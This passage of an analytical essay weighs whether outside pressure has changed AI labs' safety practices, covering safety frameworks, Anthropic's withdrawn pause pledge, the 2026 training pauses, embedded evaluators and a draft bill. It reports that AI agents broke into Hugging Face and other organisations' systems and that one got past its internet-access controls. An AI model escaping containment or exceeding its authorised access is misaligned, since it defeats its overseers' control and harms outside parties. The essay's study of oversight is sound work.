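4. The company kept to it when competition made it inconvenient.
5. No other explanation fits the facts as well.

Few cases meet all five criteria. Google dropped Project Maven, as its staff had asked, and gave up some business, but in 2025 it withdrew the pledge it had made when it dropped the project. OpenAI lost almost nothing by dropping the exit agreements, so it had no competitive reason to bring them back.

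### A board seat at OpenAI

In March 2017 Open Philanthropy granted OpenAI $30 million over three years, and Holden Karnofsky, who then led the foundation, joined OpenAI's board. OpenAI was still purely a non-profit, and its founders had announced pledges of $1 billion. In its announcement, the foundation said it expected most of the benefit to come from the partnership rather than the money, and that it hoped to use the partnership to influence OpenAI's approach to safety and governance. It also disclosed that Karnofsky shared a house with two OpenAI researchers, Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, and was engaged to Amodei's sister.

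The foundation did not publish what it wanted OpenAI to do, so nobody can check whether OpenAI did it. While Karnofsky was a director, OpenAI set up a for-profit arm and took $1 billion from Microsoft. He may have improved those decisions or prevented worse ones, but outsiders can't verify that, just as they can't verify what Demis Hassabis achieved in Google's negotiations with the Pentagon. By the time Karnofsky left the board in 2021, his wife had co-founded Anthropic.

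Helen Toner, who had worked at Open Philanthropy, became a director later that year. In November 2023 she and three other directors voted to dismiss Sam Altman, but the staff reversed the decision within five days.

The grant may also have helped OpenAI grow. OpenAI later said its non-profit had received about $130 million in total donations, so the foundation had supplied nearly a quarter of the money. The foundation's approval probably also reassured recruits who worried about safety. If OpenAI sped up a dangerous race, any such help counts against the grant.

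### How safety frameworks spread

METR's engagement has achieved more. In 2023, when it was still called ARC Evals, it developed the idea that became the frontier safety framework. Anthropic published the first such policy in September 2023 and thanked ARC Evals for its help. OpenAI followed in December and Google DeepMind in May 2024. That month, 16 companies promised at a summit in Seoul to publish frameworks, and by the end of 2025 METR counted 12 that had done so. California's SB 53 has since made frameworks compulsory for the largest developers.

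METR had asked for a specific kind of safety framework, and several competing companies adopted it. Their frameworks tie safeguards to capability thresholds, a structure the companies are unlikely to have invented separately. But governments were also asking for published safety policies at the time, so it is clearer that METR influenced what the frameworks contain than that it persuaded companies to write them.

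In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive describes a "Race to the Top", in which rivals copy a responsible company because they want to hire the same people (Amodei, 2026). He asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices attracted them. Once a few candidates have done this, he writes, the other companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. Ordinary job applicants could plausibly influence a lab this way. But Amodei is describing the success of his own strategy, and a rival can be interested in a practice without adopting it.

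A company gives up little by publishing a framework, because it chooses its own thresholds and can revise them later. In April 2025 OpenAI added a clause that let it adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

Companies also make general promises that they keep only in part. Between 2023 and 2024, 16 companies made voluntary commitments to the White House, including to test their models and protect them from theft. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), Wang, Huang and colleagues scored each company on what it had publicly disclosed about keeping its commitments. OpenAI scored highest, at 83 percent, and the average was just over half. The average for securing model weights, the learned numbers a thief would need to run a model, was 17 percent, and 11 of the 16 companies scored zero.

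Those scores measure disclosure more than conduct. A company with excellent security would score zero if it said nothing about it, and it might have good reasons for not doing so. OpenAI's first place therefore doesn't show that it was the safest of the 16. The results do suggest that companies find it easiest to keep promises they can fulfill by publishing a document.

### Anthropic withdraws its promise to pause

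Anthropic's original framework committed it to pausing if its models became more capable than its safeguards could handle, whatever its competitors did. In February 2026 the company removed that pledge. It argued that pausing alone would let less cautious rivals dominate the industry and make the industry less safe overall, according to The Straits Times' *‘They’re playing with our lives’* (2026). Under the new version, Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, as Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). It promised instead to publish regular risk reports and a list of safety goals.

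Anthropic co-founder Jared Kaplan told Time magazine that the company would help nobody by stopping training while competitors moved ahead. Chris Painter of METR told the magazine that the change showed how far risk assessment methods had fallen behind the models. He worried that without fixed thresholds, the danger could build gradually and never set off an alarm.

Anthropic justifies the new version of its promise to pause with the race rationale, and the company may be right about what rivals would do. But such a promise matters most when rivals are close behind, and the new version lets Anthropic carry on in that situation. Suppose three labs are within a month of each other. None has a significant lead, so a rule like Anthropic's would not require any of them to pause, however dangerous their models became.

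In the company's defence, it changed the promise openly before breaking it. If it was never going to pause alone, staff and legislators were better off knowing that. Still, the pledge was the most demanding commitment in any framework, and it lasted less than two and a half years.

### The pauses of 2026

Both OpenAI and Anthropic did interrupt their work later that year. The main events came in this order:

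- **18 August.** OpenAI announced a two-week pause in part of the training of its latest models, a month after it discovered that its agents had probably broken into Hugging Face. According to its *Path to Astra* (2026), it held back its largest planned training run until 28 August.
- **31 August.** Anthropic, whose models had also entered other organisations' systems, said in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had stopped outside cybersecurity tests and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.
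- **12 September.** Amodei published the first part of *We Must Pace the Frontier*.
- **25 September.** By this date OpenAI had announced a wider pause, covering most training and use of tools by its most capable models. Five days earlier, an agent in training had got past the controls on its internet access. Reuters then reported that OpenAI had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests.
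- **30 November.** Amodei announced in his second essay that Anthropic had put off the start of pretraining for its next model from November to January.

In September Amodei proposed three steps: outside evaluators with the same access as employees, cooperation between industry and democratic governments to control the pace of AI, and safety talks between the United States and China. He also supported keeping export controls on China. In November he proposed five principles for American legislation. Companies would have to assess the risks of training a model, using it internally, and releasing it. Government agencies or licensed outsiders would test the models, and embedded evaluators would check how companies behaved. Developers would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model to improve its successors. Authorities could block training or release when a model's safeguards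 were too weak for its abilities.

Amodei still thinks stopping AI development is neither feasible nor desirable, but says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. Unlike the 2023 policy, this condition depends on the company's own judgment.

Anthropic says it will delay pretraining its next AI model by at least six weeks, and longer if its protections are not good enough by January. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) reports that the company has moved dozens of technical staff to safety-related work, mainly from the teams that train and run models, and is moving more than 100 others. Even 200 people would be under 4 percent of its 5,300 employees, though a much larger share of the teams they came from.

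A six-week pause would erase most of a two-month lead over competitors, but only a small part of a one-year lead. Smaller experiments are continuing, and Amodei acknowledges that they will make up some of the lost time, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (2026). Anthropic also released two new frontier models in November, as Actualno's *Страх от загуба на контрол* (2026) noted. Anthropic's shares rose about 5 percent on the day of the pause announcement. Share prices move for many reasons, but investors evidently did not see the delay as a disaster.

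Anthropic will also try waiting 14 days after training a new frontier model before using it in research to make later models more capable. That is less than a quarter of the shortest waiting period Amodei wants the law to require. The difference fits his argument that a company can safely give up more if its rivals must do the same, but it also shows how little a company that believes this will give up alone.

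### What caused the pauses

The summer incidents best explain OpenAI's pauses. Both pauses followed the discovery that the company's agents had escaped their limits, and OpenAI said it would resume only with better controls. "Pacing the Frontier" came out three weeks before the August announcement, but it did not ask OpenAI to stop any training. Google employees signed it too, but Google is not known to have paused training that summer.

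Employees could still have influenced the decision to pause. After a break-in, somebody has to argue for stopping work rather than just repairing the fault, and a lab with no worried employees might have made the repair and carried on. Minutes of the meetings where executives chose to pause would show who argued for it, but no company has published any.

Anthropic's November delay has no such obvious trigger. Amodei said no safety incident caused it and attributed it to the need to protect the model's weights and improve its alignment. By then Jacob Coxon had publicly resigned and hundreds of Anthropic employees had signed the July letter. Neither Coxon nor the signatories had asked for this particular delay, but the resignation and the letter may have made it easier to propose.

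Politics had also changed. Democrats won both houses of Congress on 3 November, and in an NBC exit poll more than half of voters said AI and data centres had weighed heavily on their choice, according to Lau and colleagues. Incoming committee chairs were promising investigations. *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026) placed Amodei's essay in this context. A company that expects new rules has good reason to suggest its own and to show that it can operate under them. But Amodei had been calling for regulation for months, and wrote in June, before the break-ins, that the evidence of AI's power and risks had become "undeniable".

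The share listing is harder to interpret. Anthropic listed on 19 November and announced the delay 11 days later. Announcing the delay before selling the shares would have been a better way to look responsible to investors. Anthropic may have waited because it feared that a delay would lower the price, but it had planned to start pretraining in November, so it would have had to announce a delay around then anyway. The listing can't explain the delay itself, because Anthropic had already sold the shares.

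The order of events alone can't show which of these causes was responsible, but what happens in January may help. If safety was the reason, Anthropic should be able to show METR which protections it required before the postponement and whether it has met them. If it starts on schedule without having met them, it will seem more likely that the company was acting for lawmakers' benefit.

### The promise of embedded evaluators

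Amodei's one commitment in September that did not depend on anyone else's actions was that Anthropic would admit embedded evaluators. OpenAI promised to do the same. On 29 September both companies, with Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI, signed a voluntary White House accord that included independent evaluation.

Evaluators had wanted earlier access for some time. In January 2025, METR argued that models can be dangerous before their public release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) explains why tests of a finished model are not enough. The behaviour behind the Hugging Face break-in arose much earlier in development, so a test shortly before release could not have caught it. Many risks also depend on how a company supervises a model, which outsiders can't learn by questioning the model. Apollo wants to become an embedded evaluator, so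 it would benefit if companies accepted its argument.

On 15 October Anthropic said in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had begun giving six METR employees office space, company computers and roughly the same access as its own risk assessors. They can't see customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings, but it can require narrow redactions. METR can publicly dispute those redactions without revealing what it had to remove.

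These terms were better than evaluators had reason to expect. Earlier that week, Reuters had reported that Anthropic and OpenAI wanted significant control over what outside reviewers could publish, because they feared leaks. A source quoted in Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* said Anthropic had recently become more open in the talks. The day before the announcement, METR published terms that it thought every developer should accept, including private interviews with staff and prompt publication. The timing suggests that press coverage and METR's public demands helped it negotiate, but Anthropic may already have settled the terms by then.

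METR is the only evaluator with this degree of access. SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological threats, is reviewing one chapter of a risk report and needs Anthropic's approval to publish. Evaluators in a middle tier will see more than SecureBio and can publish without approval, subject to redactions. Anthropic also chooses its evaluators, so one that criticizes the company risks losing its place.

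Anthropic compared the arrangement to the inspectors whom regulators station in large banks. Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs replied in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab". He expected them to spend most of their time keeping up with documents. Anthropic has roughly 880 employees for every METR researcher inside the company. However, the researchers don't need to audit everything if they can choose what to examine without warning, because staff can't know which shortcut they will find.

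Anthropic has therefore begun to keep its promise, while OpenAI has only run a pilot with METR and Redwood, from which it withheld some findings. The arrangement requires both companies to give up some secrecy and staff time but doesn't stop them from training anything. It is also too new to show whether they would accept a damaging report just before an important release.

### Anthropic's draft bill

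While Amodei was publicly calling for rules, Anthropic was privately showing members of Congress a draft AI safety bill, which Politico published on 16 October. Under the draft, the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of harm above the thresholds in SB 53 ($1 billion in damage, or 50 deaths or serious injuries). The risk had to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control.

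Even then, the Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court in Washington to block the model, and no other federal agency could step in, as Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill* reported. The draft would also override state laws on public disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting. In June, Anthropic had asked Congress not to block state laws without a "rigorous" federal one, according to Reuters' *Anthropic urges US not to block state AI laws* (2026).

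Critics compared the draft with the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill already before the House. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, thought the draft was much weaker and read as if business interests had won out over safety. Charlie Bullock of LawAI gave Anthropic some credit for proposing "a pretty reasonable AI safety bill", and thought its terms on evaluators' access improved on the FRONTIER Act. But he noted that the draft did not require evaluators to be licensed. Evaluators might therefore compete to offer the easiest checks at the lowest price, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*.

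In an episode of the 80,000 Hours podcast, Wiblin focused on who could stop a dangerous project. Under the draft, an order to halt a model would expire after 45 days, and the government would then have to prove its whole case again. He thought it unclear whether even a credible 10 percent chance of human extinction within a year would count as imminent. The draft also included a clause to take away states' power to halt a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk, but a drafting gap meant the clause had no effect as written. He thought that in practice Anthropic would mostly decide for itself whether its work had become too dangerous.

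Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, answered the critics in a statement that Mowshowitz reproduced in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*. He described the draft as an early text for discussion that did not include everything the company wanted. He wrote that courts should apply a real standard because the power to halt a model could be abused, but that the bar "can't be so high that the power never gets used". He said the thresholds came from California law and that it was probably time to reconsider them. He added that some members of Congress had deep reservations about passing a bill that did not limit regulation at either the state or the federal level.

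Cimino promised to revise the section on state laws to make clearer that states could set standards for evaluators and regulate labs' ability to shut a model down. Wiblin replied that this still did not let a state order a halt.

Both sides had a reasonable fear. The Trump administration had already barred Anthropic from Pentagon contracts and forced it to suspend its best models that year, as Yeni Şafak reported in *Anthropic proposes federal AI safety law to Congress*. Wiblin and Bullock both acknowledged that a company with that experience would not want to give the executive an easy way to shut it down. But Wiblin pointed out that the draft could have let state attorneys general take a case to the same court. That would have added a check without giving the president more power. Cimino did not explain in the statement why Anthropic had left this out.

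Cimino said that the draft required companies to report a model that breaks containment and enters outside systems, so OpenAI would have had to report the Hugging Face break-in. But the break-in caused far less damage than the $1 billion threshold, so officials would have had no grounds to stop the model unless they could show that something far worse was imminent.

Six weeks later, Amodei's second essay went further than Cimino had. He wanted federal law to set a minimum that states could exceed in many areas, and he wanted authorities to be able to block a model's training as well as its release. If Anthropic follows the essay when it revises the bill, the critics will have gotten much of what they asked for. But the essay is an outline and leaves open whether a state could halt a training run.

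The critics may not have caused the change. The FRONTIER Act had also restricted state laws, until its Democratic sponsor, Lori Trahan, announced on 19 November that stricter state laws would survive, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). Her party had just won Congress, so by 30 November Anthropic would have struggled to get its original terms even if it had still wanted them. The promise to revise the bill is better evidence of the critics' influence, because it came within four days of the leak and before the election.

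### Does modest pressure have a remarkable record?

Wiblin used the draft bill to argue that more people should hold AI companies to account. He called the record of such work "pretty remarkable" given the modest effort put into it, because many people in the companies want to do the right thing and the companies fear losing staff who decide they are working for the bad guys. He urged Anthropic employees to speak up and said the policy team would probably see reason if they did.

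The responses of the three companies he criticised that autumn give his claim mixed support. Anthropic promised a revision within days, mostly in response to posts and articles by a few people. OpenAI was widely criticised for dismissing Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, but it defended the decision and is not known to have reinstated them. Google kept its Pentagon contract despite about 1,000 signatures and several resignations.

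The table applies the test for influence to the main cases. It includes the exit agreements, which support his claim best.

| Case | Demand | Change | Cost to the company | Has it lasted? | Main rival explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open Philanthropy's grant, 2017 | A say in safety and governance, with no specific request | None that outsiders can trace | None known | – | – |
| First safety frameworks, 2023–24 | Thresholds tied to safeguards | Several labs published them | Low, apart from Anthropic's pause pledge | Frameworks yes, pause pledge no | Requests from governments |
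| OpenAI's exit agreements, 2024 | Release staff; leave vested shares alone | OpenAI did both | Almost none | No known reversal | None as good |
| OpenAI's pauses, 2026 | No known public request for these pauses | Stopped some training; shelved a release | Several weeks and a product | Temporary by design | The incidents themselves |
| Embedded evaluators, 2026 | Early access and freedom to publish | METR admitted to Anthropic; pilot at OpenAI | Some secrecy and staff time | Too early to say | The incidents; the White House accord |
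| Anthropic's draft bill, 2026 | Easier to stop a model; keep state powers | Promised revision; broader principles | Unknown until new text appears | Too early to say | The election; changes to the FRONTIER Act |
| Anthropic's training delay, 2026 | No known public request for this delay | At least six weeks | Part of its lead | Under review in January | Politics; the company's own safety standards |

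Wiblin's claim is about results relative to effort, so a few successes that took little effort could justify it even if most attempts fail. Changing OpenAI's exit agreements took only one journalist, some documents and a handful of former employees, and it benefited hundreds of people. The case also supports his second reason, since OpenAI had angered the people it needed to keep.

But the companies also gave up little. They published policies, removed contract terms, added tests and gave evaluators access, none of which prevents a company from training its next model on schedule. Some of these changes could matter later, because an evaluator who finds a serious fault gives staff and legislators something specific to act on.

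No outsider has clearly persuaded an AI lab to give up a lead. Anthropic withdrew its promise to pause when competition made it harder to keep. OpenAI paused after its agents escaped its control, and Anthropic chose how long its own delay would last. If persuasion played a part in the pause or the delay, it probably happened inside the company, where outsiders can't see it.

Wiblin's two reasons also apply more to some changes than to others. Fear of losing staff gives a company a strong motive to fix whatever embarrasses its employees, but a weaker one to slow down, because many employees accept the race with rivals as a reason to keep going and nearly all of them own shares. Pressure from staff would be more likely to win a delay if employees thought rivals would delay too, and the law Amodei proposes would give them a reason to think so.
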